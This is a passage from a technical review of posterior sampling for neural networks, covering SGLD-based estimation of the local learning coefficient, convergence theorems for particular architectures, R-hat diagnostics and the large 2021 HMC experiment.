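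The condition on the starting point is the one that Bandeira and colleagues showed to be essential in general. For networks, though, the curvature condition fails even when the chain starts exactly at the truth. At (1, 1) in the toy network, the Hessian of the loss term has eigenvalues 2A and 0, and the second stays 0 no matter how much data is added. The same happens in any ReLU network, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the loss unchanged. The prior adds some curvature in these directions, but that curvature does not grow with N.

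The mass condition also fails. A surrogate could match the toy potential only where the potential is convex, which leaves out about 27% of the valley's mass at A = 20 and close to half when A is large.

### Tying the chain to the trained weights

The most common device for large networks is simpler. One adds a quadratic penalty for leaving w\*, so that the sampler targets the local posterior

exp(−nβ·L_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w\*|²)

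up to a constant. L_n is the mean loss over n examples, and γ is the localisation strength. The penalty adds γ to the curvature in every direction, and a large enough γ makes the target log-concave wherever the chain is likely to go. The requirement is that γ exceeds nβ times the steepest downward curvature of L_n in that region.

The toy network without its prior shows what this takes. On the diagonal w1 = w2, the curvature across the diagonal is A(1 − w1·w2) + γ. The product w1·w2 typically deviates from 1 by 1/√A. To keep the potential convex out to two such deviations, one needs

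γ ≥ A · (2/√A) = 2√A

which is about 11 at A = 30. Beyond that region the potential still curves downwards, so the target is not log-concave as a whole.

Published values of γ are much smaller than the toy threshold. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, sampled around trained transformers with 2.65 million weights, using γ = 0.01 and nβ = 30. Their squared-error loss omits the factor ½ that the toy potential includes, so for inputs of variance 1 their nβ corresponds to A = 60. The toy threshold is then 15.5, about 1,500 times the γ they used.

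This comparison is only an illustration, because A measures how sharply the loss responds to one product of two weights, and in a transformer this varies enormously between weights. But for any network, with γ = 0.01 and nβ = 30, the local target is convex only if the curvature of the mean loss never falls below about −0.0003 anywhere the chain goes. Nobody has shown this for a trained transformer.

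A penalty this weak also doesn't confine the chain to one valley. In the toy network with γ = 0.01, it adds only 0.04 to the potential at the opposite minimum (−1, −1). At A = 60, the chain stays in its valley because of the barrier of height 30 between the two.

### Estimating the local learning coefficient

The main use of this local posterior is to estimate the LLC. Lau and colleagues built their method on singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models with degenerate minima. It has five steps:

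1. Train the network to weights w\*.
2. Set the inverse temperature to β = 1/log n. For a million examples nβ is then about 72,000, whereas in the ordinary posterior it would be a million.
3. Run SGLD from w\* on the local posterior. Each step adds noise and moves the weights by −h times (nβ · minibatch gradient + γ(w − w\*)), where the minibatch gradient is that of the mean loss.
4. Discard the early steps, until the loss stops rising, and average the minibatch losses over the rest. The gradient computation already produces these losses, so the average costs nothing extra.
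5. Compute the estimate, nβ(E[L_n] − L_n(w\*)), where E[L_n] is the average from step 4.

The volume law explains why this difference measures λ. Let u be the excess of the loss over its value at w\*. The volume of weights with excess below u grows like u^λ, so the volume density at u is proportional to u^(λ−1). The local posterior multiplies this density by exp(−nβu), so u follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying this mean by nβ gives λ.

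In an ordinary bowl, each of the d directions contributes ½ to the estimate. If the multiplied loss has curvature k in some direction, the penalty reduces that direction's contribution to

½ · k/(k + γ)

A γ of 15.5 would therefore reduce the contribution of a direction with curvature 1 to 6% of its correct value. A penalty strong enough to make the toy target convex would hide the shallow directions that the estimate is supposed to count. Lau and colleagues warn of this effect and suggest a γ between 1 and 10 for chains that become unstable or drift to lower loss.

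Choosing nβ involves a similar compromise. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that a larger nβ keeps the chain closer to w\* and reduces the bias but makes the estimate noisier, while too small a value lets the chain cross into another basin. The bias shrinks only like 1/log(nβ). For the toy loss (w1·w2)² on the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, λ is ½, but a perfect sampler would give an estimate of 0.39 at nβ = 1,000 and 0.44 at nβ = 1,000,000.

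The theory behind the estimator also has a gap that would remain even if SGLD sampled perfectly. Under Watanabe's theorem, the estimate is correct on average as n grows if the prior is confined to a bounded region, but the Gaussian penalty has no such boundary. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the tethered version measures the same λ under suitable conditions on γ, which they leave for future work.

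### Uses in interpretability research

Interpretability researchers study which structures form inside networks during training, and they use the LLC to measure a solution's complexity. A lower LLC means more nearby weight settings work almost equally well. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a tiny network that has to store six features in two hidden dimensions. They calculated exact LLCs of 7 for a solution that arranges five features in a pentagon and 8.5 for one that arranges all six in a hexagon and has lower loss. In training runs, the estimated LLC jumped up whenever the loss dropped.

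Carroll and colleagues used the LLC to explain why some transformers first learn a general method and later abandon it. They trained transformers on regression problems drawn from a fixed set. With sets of intermediate size, the networks first approximated ridge regression, which also works on new problems, and then specialised to the problems in the set. The estimated LLC of the specialised solution increased with the size of the set, and it overtook that of ridge regression at around the size where networks began to approximate ridge regression before specialising. This fits their explanation that training moves from simple solutions to more accurate but more complex ones.

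Lau and colleagues found that when they trained ResNet-18 with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum, the estimated LLC fell and test accuracy rose. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) relates LLC estimates for transformers to how well the models compress, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) adapts the estimator to reinforcement learning. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) samples the weights of whole models, layers and single attention heads, which are the transformer components that move information between positions in a text.

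These studies mostly compare estimates with one another, which is less demanding than getting each value right. They also apply the estimator to snapshots taken in the middle of training, which may not be near a local minimum. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* notes that w\* must be near one for the estimate to be interpreted as an LLC. The estimate can be negative if the chain reaches a lower loss than at w\*. In the ResNet experiments, Lau and colleagues removed the few negative or divergent results by hand.

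### Tests against known answers

Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, compared SGLD with MALA, which needs the full dataset at every step. They used ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 20 units and datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. The two samplers gave nearly identical estimates at every dataset size, and SGLD was much faster on large datasets.

The agreement shows that minibatches and the missing accept/reject step did little harm in this case. It doesn't show that either chain had explored the whole local posterior, because both started at the same w\* and used the same step size. The setting also favoured SGLD because the network at w\* had generated the labels without noise, so every example's gradient was zero there and minibatch error was small nearby. With real labels, there is minibatch error at w\*, which can make SGLD's samples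 spread far too widely.

A stronger test needs networks whose true LLC is known. Deep linear networks are suitable because a formula that Miki Aoyagi published in 2024 gives the smallest LLC among all their optimal weight settings. Lau and colleagues compared this value with estimates at random optimal points, so they were strictly testing against a lower bound. Hitchcock and Hoogland instead constructed optimal points whose own LLC is known. Their "special" points are the most degenerate, so Aoyagi's formula applies exactly, and they tested these in networks of up to about 100 million weights. Their "generic" points are usually less degenerate. Calculating the LLC at a generic point means solving a series of integer optimisation problems, which limited those networks to about 10,000 weights.

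They ran five samplers on 100 learning problems per experiment:

- plain SGLD
- RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD and an Adam-like version, which both adapt the step size of each weight
- SGHMC, which adds momentum
- SGNHT, which adds momentum and adjusts the friction as it runs

Each estimate came from one chain of 50,000 steps with γ = 1, and only the last 5,000 steps counted.

Every sampler estimated the average LLC accurately at some step size. The two adaptive samplers did so over a wider range of step sizes and with less scatter, although adaptive samplers of this kind do not converge to the exact posterior. They also ranked pairs of networks by LLC correctly more often, and did so at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values. Their advantage was clear at 1 and 10 million weights, smaller at 100 million and uncertain at 100,000.

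The comparison of special and generic points gave a different ranking. With its best step size, SGLD's LLC estimates were accurate at generic points but consistently too low at special ones. Larger steps helped little and caused more numerical failures. The adaptive samplers instead overestimated the LLC at generic points, which Hitchcock and Hoogland cannot explain. The two momentum samplers did best across both kinds of point. This comparison used the small networks, so it is unknown whether the ranking at generic points holds at 100 million weights.

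Hitchcock and Hoogland knew the benchmark's true answer and could choose the step size that came closest to it, but users of a language model have to judge by indirect signs. Too large a step size is easier to detect with RMSProp-SGLD, which then returns impossible values, far above d/2, or breaks down numerically, whereas SGLD can return plausible wrong answers.

They confirmed this on a transformer with four layers of attention heads, trained on ordinary text. They estimated one head's LLC throughout training, using step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003. RMSProp-SGLD gave similar curves across step sizes and fewer loss spikes than SGLD, whose curves were inconsistent. There was no true value to compare with, so the experiment tests the estimates' stability but not their accuracy.

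### How far the chains travel

Hitchcock and Hoogland say that no existing theory explains why the estimates are so good. They add that convergence proofs might be possible for bounded sets of weights, but these would not cover their experiments, which place no bound on the weights. They see a central issue in the "effective support" of the chains, meaning the region a chain actually explores.

The published settings suggest that γ does not determine this region in many experiments. In a direction where the loss is flat, noise alone spreads a weight over a distance of √(steps · ε), while the penalty would eventually limit the spread to 1/√γ.

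| Experiment with plain SGLD | γ | Steps | ε | Spread from noise alone | Limit set by γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, linear networks of 100 million weights | 1 | 50,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.03 | 1 |
| Lau and colleagues, language model of 3.4 million weights | 100 | 200 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| Carroll and colleagues, transformers of 2.65 million weights | 0.01 | 4,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.45 | 10 |
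| *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, one attention head | 0.012 | 160 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.06 | 9 |

The penalty confines the chain only in the second row. In the other rows, the noise moves the chain less than a twentieth of the distance at which the penalty would take hold, so the run length determines the size of the neighbourhood. By the log-concave theory, a chain with the settings of Carroll and colleagues needs about 1/(γh), or four million, steps to lose its dependence on its starting point in a flat direction, but theirs ran for 4,000. In the last row, the average also includes the steps nominally set aside as burn-in.

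The diagnostics of Carroll and colleagues are consistent with this. The Geweke diagnostic, a standard test that compares the early and late parts of a chain, suggested that most of their chains were far from converged. They discounted the test as oversensitive, because the average loss differed between the two parts by less than 1% at 16 of 25 checkpoints and by less than 2% at 22.

An unconverged chain can still give the right LLC. In the toy network without its prior, the LLC of ½ comes entirely from fluctuations up and down the walls. These settle in a time of about 1/(2A), so a chain that stays near (1, 1) gives the right value quickly.

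This shortcut is less reliable where valleys cross. For the loss (w1·w2)², the valleys are the two axes, which cross at the origin. Near the origin, the loss hardly rises until the chain has moved some way out in both weights, and a chain that is too short gives too low an estimate. Hitchcock and Hoogland's special points lie at such crossings, so short chains could partly explain SGLD's underestimates there, although nobody has tested this.

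## Guarantees proved for particular kinds of network

A few theorems cover actual networks, mostly ones with a single hidden layer. They differ in the networks they allow, their assumptions, what they prove converges, and the size of their constants. They also differ in how much the data can influence the posterior under their assumptions, which matters because a posterior that hardly differs from its prior is easy to sample but of little use.

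In this section, a network has d inputs and k hidden units per layer, the dataset has N examples, and β multiplies the mean loss. The ordinary posterior for squared error with unit noise therefore has β = N.

### Two-layer networks with strong weight decay

Kumar and colleagues study networks of the form f(x) = Σ a_j·σ(w_j·x) with any number of hidden units. The output weights a_j stay fixed, and σ is smooth and bounded, like tanh. The target is

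exp(−β · [mean loss + (λ/2)|w|²])

where |w|² is the sum of the squares of all hidden weights. If λ exceeds a threshold, the target satisfies a Poincaré inequality, and ULA converges to it in Rényi divergence for any data. For an activation with slope at most 1 and inputs of length at most B, the threshold is

- 2B²|a|² for squared error
- B²|a|²/2 for the logistic loss

It does not depend on the width if |a| stays the same as units are added. For a Rényi divergence of ε, the number of steps is of order

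k·d · C_P² · S² · R²/ε

where R is the Rényi divergence at the start and S depends on how smooth the potential is. The paper's bound on the smoothness constant of the loss itself grows like k^(3/2). The theorem gives no value for the Poincaré constant C_P, and Kumar and colleagues list bounding it as a very challenging open question.

If the activation is bounded, so is the loss, and Holley and Stroock's rule then gives a finite constant for every positive λ, even below the threshold. In one of the experiments, with tanh units, |a| = 2, B = ½, labels between −2 and 2, and β = 10,000, that constant is about exp(500,000) for 16 hidden units of equal output weight.

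The threshold does much better than this, for a simple reason: it often makes the target log-concave. The loss on one example can curve downwards by at most |f − y|·|a_j|·B² times the largest second derivative of σ, which is 0.77 for tanh. If all output weights have the same size, |f| is at most √k·|a|, and the downward curvature is at most

0.77·B²·(|a|² + |a|·|y|/√k)

This is below the threshold 2B²|a|² unless the labels exceed about 1.6·√k·|a|. In the experiment's setting with 16 equal units, the regularised loss has curvature of at least 1.04 everywhere, so C_P is at most about 0.0001 and the clean rates for strongly log-concave targets apply. The theorem adds something new only when the output weights are very unequal, the activation bends sharply or the labels are large, and in those cases nobody knows a useful value of C_P.

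The penalty is also much stronger than an ordinary prior. Because β multiplies it, λ = 2 with β = N = 1,000 gives a Gaussian prior with precision 2,000, or a standard deviation of 0.022 per weight. A standard Gaussian prior would correspond to λ = 0.001.

The experiments fitted the function 2 sin(πx) for x between −½ and ½, with λ just above its threshold of 2. The training loss ended between 1.50 and 1.56 at every width from 16 to 1,024, which is about what a heavily shrunken network would give. For evenly spread inputs, a nearly linear network at the optimum of the penalised loss would have a slope of about 0.7, compared with 4.9 for the least-squares line. Its mean squared error would be about 1.48, compared with 2 for a network that always outputs zero. Kumar and colleagues argue that the regulariser does not dominate, because noisier labels led to a higher loss, but label noise raises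 the loss of any predictor, including one that ignores the data.

Kumar and colleagues also bound the expected loss on new data. Tsipory and colleagues object that such bounds are too large to be useful when the number of weights exceeds β, because they include a term of order (number of weights)·log(β)/β. For the ordinary posterior, β is the number of training examples, so the objection applies to every network with more weights than training examples.

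### Log-concave coupling

A posterior that is not log-concave may still be a mixture of log-concave pieces. *Rapid Bayesian Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling* (McDonald and Barron, 2024) uses this fact for networks f(x) = Σ c_j·ψ(w_j·x) whose output weights c_j are fixed at V/k or −V/k. The inputs lie between −1 and 1, and ψ has two bounded derivatives. The prior on each unit's weights is uniform over the ℓ1 ball, where the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. The loss is half the squared error.

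The construction adds one extra random variable for every pair of an example i and a unit j:

1. Find how strongly the potential can curve downwards. If the weights move in a direction u, with part u_j for unit j, the downward curvature is at most ρ0·Σ(u_j·x_i)². Here ρ0 = a2·β·C·V/(N·k), where a2 bounds |ψ''| and C bounds the error |f − y|.
2. Given the weights, draw ξ_ij from a Gaussian with mean w_j·x_i and variance 1/ρ, where ρ = 2ρ0.
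3. Consider the weights given ξ. Their potential has the extra term (ρ/2)·Σ(ξ_ij − w_j·x_i)², which curves upwards by ρ·Σ(u_j·x_i)². This outweighs the downward curvature, so the weights given ξ are log-concave.
4. Draw ξ from its own distribution, then draw the weights given ξ. The result is an exact posterior sample.

The proximal sampler also adds Gaussian noise to make a conditional distribution log-concave, but it has to alternate between its two draws many times. Here one draw of each is enough, provided that ξ itself has a log-concave distribution. Its potential has the Hessian

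ρ·(I − ρ·Cov)

where Cov is the covariance matrix of the values w_j·x_i given ξ. Log-concavity therefore requires that no combination of these values with unit length has a variance above 1/ρ. A high-dimensional prior helps, because the variance of a single weight under the uniform prior on the ℓ1 ball is of order 1/d². The typical size of w_j·x_i is then at most of order 1/√d.

McDonald and Barron prove that the variance is small enough if

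k·d ≥ A3·β² and k·log(2kd/δ) ≤ β

for a number δ of at most about 0.05. The proof restricts ξ to a set that contains it with probability at least 1 − δ, and the two-step draw with the restricted ξ still gives the exact posterior. For tanh units with V = 1 and labels between −1 and 1, their formula gives A3 ≈ 780. With β = N = 1,000, the product k·d must be at least 780 million, while k can be at most about 41. The inputs then need about 19 million dimensions.

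The theorem covers datasets with fewer inputs if the user repeats each input many times. The network can still represent the same functions, but the prior changes because the weights on the copies of an input largely cancel out.

This condition makes the posterior almost identical to the prior, so a sampler that simply drew from the prior would be nearly right. In the example, the network's output has a standard deviation of at most about √(2/(k·d)) under the prior, or 0.00005. The log-likelihood is close to β times the average of y·f over the examples, plus a constant, so its standard deviation under the prior is at most 1,000 × 0.00005 = 0.05. More data do not change this bound, because the required k·d grows like β².

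McDonald and Barron report the same conflict from the statistical side. They proved that a posterior of this kind predicts well when the prior is on a discrete grid of weights, and they proved fast sampling, but they could not prove both for the same model. They conjecture that conditioning on ξ does not raise the variance above its prior value. If so, the requirement in the example would fall to about k·d ≥ 4β, or 4,000 instead of 780 million. At that size the log-likelihood could vary by about 20 under the prior, so the data could noticeably affect the posterior.

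The theorem also treats the log-concave sampler as a black box. Computing the gradient for ξ requires the average weights given ξ, which must be estimated with a separate Markov chain at every step. The log density of the weights given ξ has no curvature in directions orthogonal to every training input, so only the boundary of the ℓ1 ball confines the sampler in those directions.

An earlier paper takes a different route to the same goal. McDonald and Barron (2024), in *Log-Concave Coupling for Sampling Neural Net Posteriors*, add units one at a time, each fitted to the errors r_i that the previous units leave. The density of the new unit's weights is proportional to exp(α·Σ r_i·ψ(w·x_i)) times the prior. With a Gaussian prior, both steps of the coupling are log-concave in any dimension if the prior variance is at most

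1/(α · a2 · max|r_i| · λ_max)

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of Σ x_i·x_iᵀ. But the downward curvature of the original potential is at most α·a2·max|r_i|·λ_max, and a prior with this variance already cancels it. The density is therefore log-concave without any extra variable. The coupling helps only at larger variances, and although the paper proves that some larger variances work, it does not say how much larger they can be.

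### Many units as a single distribution

Another approach is to let the number of units k go to infinity and track the distribution μ of the weights w_j across units. The network is written as an average, f(x) = (1/k)·Σ h(w_j, x), so in the limit its output is the average of h(w, x) over μ. This output is linear in μ, so the squared error is convex in μ, although it is not convex in the weights. Reordering the units does not change μ, so the k! reordered copies of a solution correspond to a single μ.

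Suppose each weight has a standard Gaussian prior. Under the Langevin diffusion for the posterior, each unit then follows

dw = −(β/k)·∇U(w) dt − w dt + √2 dB

where U(w) is the average over the examples of (f(x_i) − y_i)·h(w, x_i). The units influence each other only through f. This process is called mean-field Langevin dynamics. It lowers the quantity

G(μ) = (β/k)·(mean loss) + KL(μ ‖ prior)

which is convex in μ and has a single minimiser.

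The proof of a convergence rate resembles the one for ordinary Langevin diffusion. At any moment, let p be the distribution that a single unit would settle into if f stayed fixed, which is proportional to exp(−(β/k)·U(w) − |w|²/2). G falls at the rate FI(μ‖p). If p satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality with constant C, this rate is at least (2/C)·KL(μ‖p), and convexity implies that KL(μ‖p) is at least the gap between G and its minimum. That gap therefore shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2t/C). In 2022 Lénaïc Chizat and, separately, Atsushi Nitanda, Denny Wu and Taiji Suzuki proved rates of this kind.

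The argument needs the same constant C for every μ that the process can pass through. Holley and Stroock's rule gives one if h is bounded. If h and the labels lie between −1 and 1, U varies by at most 4, and so

C ≤ exp(4β/k)

For the ordinary posterior with N examples and k hidden units, the exponent in the bound is 4N/k. With 1,000 examples, the bound is 55 for 1,000 units and about 2 × 10¹⁷ for 100 units. The same rule applied to all the weights at once gives exp(2,000) for 1,000 examples at any width. The data can still matter with 1,000 examples and 1,000 units, because the log-likelihood varies under the prior by order N/√k, or about 30.

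A real network has finitely many units, so its f fluctuates around the infinite-width value, and researchers call the resulting error the propagation-of-chaos error. Tsipory and colleagues note in their review that early bounds on this error grew exponentially with training time. Newer bounds for the noisy dynamics hold uniformly over time. Such bounds often control the error per unit, and an error of order 1/k per unit can add up to a constant over all k units. This suffices for predictions, which average over the units, but it does not show that the joint distribution of the weights is accurate.

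In 2024 Sinho Chewi, Atsushi Nitanda and Matthew Zhang proved that, for losses convex in μ, the joint distribution of all the units satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality whose constant does not grow with the number of units. Vempala and Wibisono's theorem then gives a step count for ULA on a finite network. If the joint constant were as small as 55, the count for a network with 1,000 tanh units, 100 inputs of total length 1 and 1,000 examples would be about 4 billion steps to reach a KL divergence of 1, up to logarithmic factors. This is probably the closest result to a clean guarantee for a network whose weights respond to the data. But Tsipory and colleagues point out that the known constants grow exponentially with the inverse temperature, and that nobody has verified these inequalities with usable constants for neural networks.

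The averaging also matters, because without the factor 1/k, which most software leaves out, the force on each unit does not shrink as the network gets wider. The theory mostly covers networks with no more than two or three layers.

### Very wide networks and their last layer

With squared error and a Gaussian prior, the weights of the last layer have an exactly Gaussian posterior once all the earlier weights are known. This suggests a change of variables. Subtract the mean of that Gaussian from the last-layer weights v and rescale by its covariance:

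φ = Σ^(−1/2)·(v − mean)

φ then has a standard Gaussian distribution whatever the earlier weights are, so it can be sampled without a Markov chain. Only the hidden weights remain to be sampled. Their density is the prior times a marginal likelihood M, which averages the likelihood over all possible last layers.

On the toy network, this removes the barrier completely. For given w1, the other weight w2 is Gaussian with mean A·w1/(A·w1² + 1) and variance 1/(A·w1² + 1). The marginal likelihood of w1 is

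M = s^(−1/2) · exp(−1/(2s)), with s = w1² + 1/A

and it is largest at s = 1. One can therefore draw w1 from the prior, keep it with probability M divided by its maximum, and then draw w2. For large A this keeps about 55% of the draws, whatever the value of A, and samples both valleys with the right weights. At A = 100 the Langevin diffusion would need about 6 × 10²⁰ time units to change valleys once.

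This rejection step works because the toy network has one hidden weight and a single slope to fit. In larger networks with many examples, M varies too much for the step to work, unless the hidden layers are very wide. If the toy network has k hidden units, with f(x) = (1/√k)·Σ v_j·w_j·x, M has the same form, but the average of the squared hidden weights replaces w1². Under the prior, this average has mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/k). For k = 100 and large A, M typically differs from its maximum by only about half a percent.

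In 2022 Jiri Hron and colleagues proved the general version. After the change of variables, the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior goes to zero as the layers get wider. The sampler in *Function-Space MCMC for Bayesian Wide Neural Networks* (2024) uses this by proposing moves that leave the prior unchanged:

w ← √(1 − b²)·w + b·ξ

where ξ is a fresh draw from the prior and b is between 0 and 1. It accepts each move with probability min(1, M(new)/M(old)), and the acceptance probability tends to 1 as the width grows, for any b. If M were exactly constant, the influence of the starting point would shrink by a factor √(1 − b²) at each step, in any dimension. With b = ½ it would fall below 1% after 33 steps. The paper does not prove a mixing time for finite width and leaves this to future work.

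*Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* (2020) tested the same limit earlier, measuring predictions instead of weights. Its experiments draw networks from the prior and keep each with probability proportional to its likelihood, which gives exact posterior samples. As width increases, the mean and covariance of the sampled functions approach those of a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian.

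In the limit, though, the user hardly needs a Markov chain, because drawing the hidden weights from the prior and the last layer from its Gaussian is already nearly exact. The hidden layers therefore learn almost nothing from the data. McDonald and Barron note that this simplification requires the number of units per example to go to infinity, and that networks with a bounded ratio behave differently. The teacher–student networks on which HMC got stuck had fewer hidden units than examples, and their hidden units did have something to learn from the data.

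### A bound on the loss of deep networks

Tsipory and colleagues prove a result for networks of any fixed depth, but it concerns only the training loss. Their networks have smooth, bounded activations, no bias terms and one output. The inputs all have the same length, and a matrix built from the first layer's outputs on them must have a smallest eigenvalue above zero, which roughly means that the network can tell them apart. The labels may be any bounded numbers. The weights start from a draw of the Gaussian prior p_0 and follow

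dw = −∇L dt − (1/β)·Λw dt + √(2/β) dB

where L is the mean squared error over two and Λ is the prior's precision matrix. This is the Langevin diffusion for the posterior π, with time rescaled by β.

The proof relies on a form of the second law of thermodynamics: the KL divergence between the distribution p_t at time t and π never increases. Since π is proportional to p_0·exp(−βL), one can write the divergence from π in terms of the divergence from p_0:

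KL(p_t‖π) = KL(p_t‖p_0) + β·E_{p_t}[L] + log Z

where Z is the normalising constant. At time zero the first term vanishes. Because the left-hand side cannot rise and the loss is never negative,

KL(p_t‖p_0) ≤ β·E_{p_0}[L]

at every time, with no assumption about barriers. Events that are extremely rare under the prior therefore stay rare. If β = 1,000 and the average starting loss is 1, an event with prior probability exp(−10,000) has probability at most about 0.1 at any time. The paper's lemma is a sharper version that uses Rényi divergences to bound the average of any non-negative function of the weights. Tsipory and colleagues call it a change-of-measure inequality, because it turns averages under p_0 into bounds under p_t.

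They apply it to the tangent kernel, the N × N matrix of inner products between the gradients of the network's outputs on different examples. If its smallest eigenvalue is at least κ, then

|∇L|² ≥ (2κ/N)·L

which is a PL condition, so the loss falls exponentially fast apart from the effect of the noise. In the toy network this eigenvalue is proportional to |w|², and it vanishes at the saddle between the valleys. In a wide network, weights with a small eigenvalue have a prior probability of at most about exp(−c·k/(N·log N)), for a constant c. If k is large compared with β·N, they stay rare throughout training.

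With the usual scaling of the weights and an input matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is of order 1, the expected loss obeys

E[L_t] ≤ (E[L_0] − floor)·exp(−c·k·t/N) + floor

The rate does not depend on β. The floor is of order N/β for one hidden layer and N²/β for deeper networks, plus a term that is tiny when k is much larger than β·N. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with 1,000 examples and a target loss of 0.1, a network with one hidden layer needs β = 10,000 and ten million units. A deeper network needs β = 10 million and ten billion units per layer, so the matrix between two hidden layers has 10²⁰ weights.

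Tsipory and colleagues explain why β cannot be much smaller than N. A separate theorem shows that when β is much smaller than N, the training loss must be close to the expected loss on new data. A bound that guaranteed a low training loss for arbitrary labels would then imply that networks can predict random labels on new examples, which is impossible.

None of this shows that the diffusion samples the posterior, because a point mass at one well-trained set of weights also has a low loss. The loss can settle long before the weights stop depending on their starting values. In the one-layer example, the loss falls within a time of about N/k = 0.0001. In directions where the loss is flat, only the prior pulls on the first-layer weights, at a rate of about d/β. With 100 inputs, the weights take a time of about 100 to stop depending on their starting values in these directions, a million times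 longer. The rate can be independent of temperature, while log-Sobolev constants are not, because the proof never requires the diffusion to move between regions of low loss.

The weights start at a draw from the prior, so at such extreme widths p_t may well be close to π, but the theorem does not prove this. It also covers only continuous time and gives no step count for ULA. In experiments with one hidden layer and β between 10N and 100N, the training loss levelled off at a value proportional to 1/β, as the theory predicts. The gradients of the network's outputs changed direction substantially during training, so these networks did not behave like linear models around their initial weights.

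### The five results compared

| Result | Network | Main conditions | What converges | Size of the constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | One hidden layer of any width, fixed output weights | Weight decay above a threshold, which amounts to a prior precision proportional to β | The distribution of ULA's weights, to the regularised target | Poincaré constant unspecified, but small where the penalty makes the loss convex |
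| McDonald and Barron | One hidden layer, fixed output weights | Uniform prior on ℓ1 balls, k·d ≥ A3·β² | Draws from log-concave distributions that combine into a posterior sample | A3 ≈ 780 in the tanh example, where the posterior nearly equals the prior |
| Mean-field Langevin dynamics | One hidden layer whose output averages the units | Bounded units, one log-Sobolev constant for the whole path | The distribution of a single unit, to a unique optimum | At most exp(4N/k) in the example, before finite-width errors |
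| *Function-Space MCMC for Bayesian Wide Neural Networks* | Any depth, with width going to infinity | Fixed dataset, Gaussian likelihood | The acceptance probability, to 1 | No mixing time at finite width |
| Tsipory and colleagues | Any fixed depth, smooth bounded activations | β at least of order N, k much larger than β·N | The expected training loss, to within a floor, in continuous time | For N = 1,000 and a loss of 0.1, about 10⁷ units with one hidden layer and 10¹⁰ per layer in deeper networks |

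## Convergence in predictions versus convergence in weights

Because no theorem gives a usable step count for a large network, practitioners run several chains and check whether their samples match. The answer depends on whether they compare weights or predictions, since chains can differ in almost every weight and still produce the same predictions.

A sampler has mixed in weight space if its distribution over w is close to the posterior, and in function space if the functions it samples have close to the distribution that the posterior induces. Mixing in weight space implies mixing in function space, because any event about the function is also an event about the weights. The converse is false, since a sampler that covers only one valley of the toy network, or only one of the reordered copies of a larger network, has mixed in function space but not in weight space.

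A sampler used only for predictions needs to mix only in function space. Estimating the local learning coefficient also requires exploring weight directions that leave the function unchanged, because the coefficient depends on the volume of weights around a solution.

On a standard regression benchmark, *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) found that the network's outputs mixed reasonably well and its weights less well. Adjustments that improved the mixing of the weights made no appreciable difference to the predictions. *Improved Analysis for Hessian-free High-resolution Monte Carlo Sampling* (2026) measures convergence for a 13-weight network on the distribution of its predicted probabilities, which does not change when hidden units are swapped. Kobialka, Kolb and Kwon (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network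 Posteriors*, add that redundancy lets weight move between units along surfaces of equal posterior probability. Carter and Sell (2025), in *Partial Trace-Class Bayesian Neural Networks*, remove some of the equivalent weight settings with a prior whose variance is smaller for later units in a layer, so that the units are no longer interchangeable.

### The R-hat diagnostic

R-hat is the standard measure of agreement between chains. Run several chains of N draws each and choose one number to monitor, such as a single weight or the predicted probability of one class for one test image. Let W be the average variance of this number within a chain, and let D be the variance of the chains' averages. Then

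R-hat = √((N − 1)/N + D/W)

If the chains agree, D is small compared with W and R-hat is close to 1.

Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend running at least four chains from widely scattered starting points. They treat the two halves of each chain as separate chains to expose any that are still drifting. They accept a sample only if R-hat is below 1.01, instead of the traditional 1.1. At 1.1 the chain averages can have a standard deviation 0.46 times that within a chain, compared with 0.14 times at 1.01. They also ask for an effective sample size above 400, meaning the draws must be as informative as 400 independent ones.

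Suppose four chains sample the toy network with a large A, two in each valley. The weight w1 averages about 1.1 in one valley and −1.1 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.48 inside each. The R-hat of w1 is about 2.6, while the R-hat of the product w1·w2 is about 1. With random starts, all four chains land in the same valley one time in eight. R-hat is then about 1 for the weights too, although the chains have missed half the posterior.

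The R-hat of weights can be misleadingly low for other reasons too. Flipping the signs of both toy weights with probability ½ after each step would preserve the posterior and bring the R-hat of w1 close to 1, but it would not improve the predictions. Matthew Hoffman makes the same point about random reorderings of hidden units in *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?*, a thread on the forum of the statistics software Stan, and calls R-hat "just a screen". Another participant notes that weights with no effect on the output follow the prior in every chain, so they look well mixed even when the other weights do not.

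Averaging R-hat over all the weights can mislead for a related reason. In *Connecting the Dots*, Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024) found that chains move more in a network's deeper hidden layers. This increases the within-chain variance W and so lowers R-hat in those layers, and the average can then hide the separate modes in the first layer.

### The HMC experiment of 2021

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov et al., 2021) is the best-known attempt to sample a network posterior accurately. Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC with gradients from the full training set and applied the accept/reject step after burn-in. Each iteration took 70,248 leapfrog steps. Running three chains for only about 300 iterations each took 512 of Google's TPU chips and more than 60 million passes through the data, compared with a few hundred passes for ordinary training of such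 a network.

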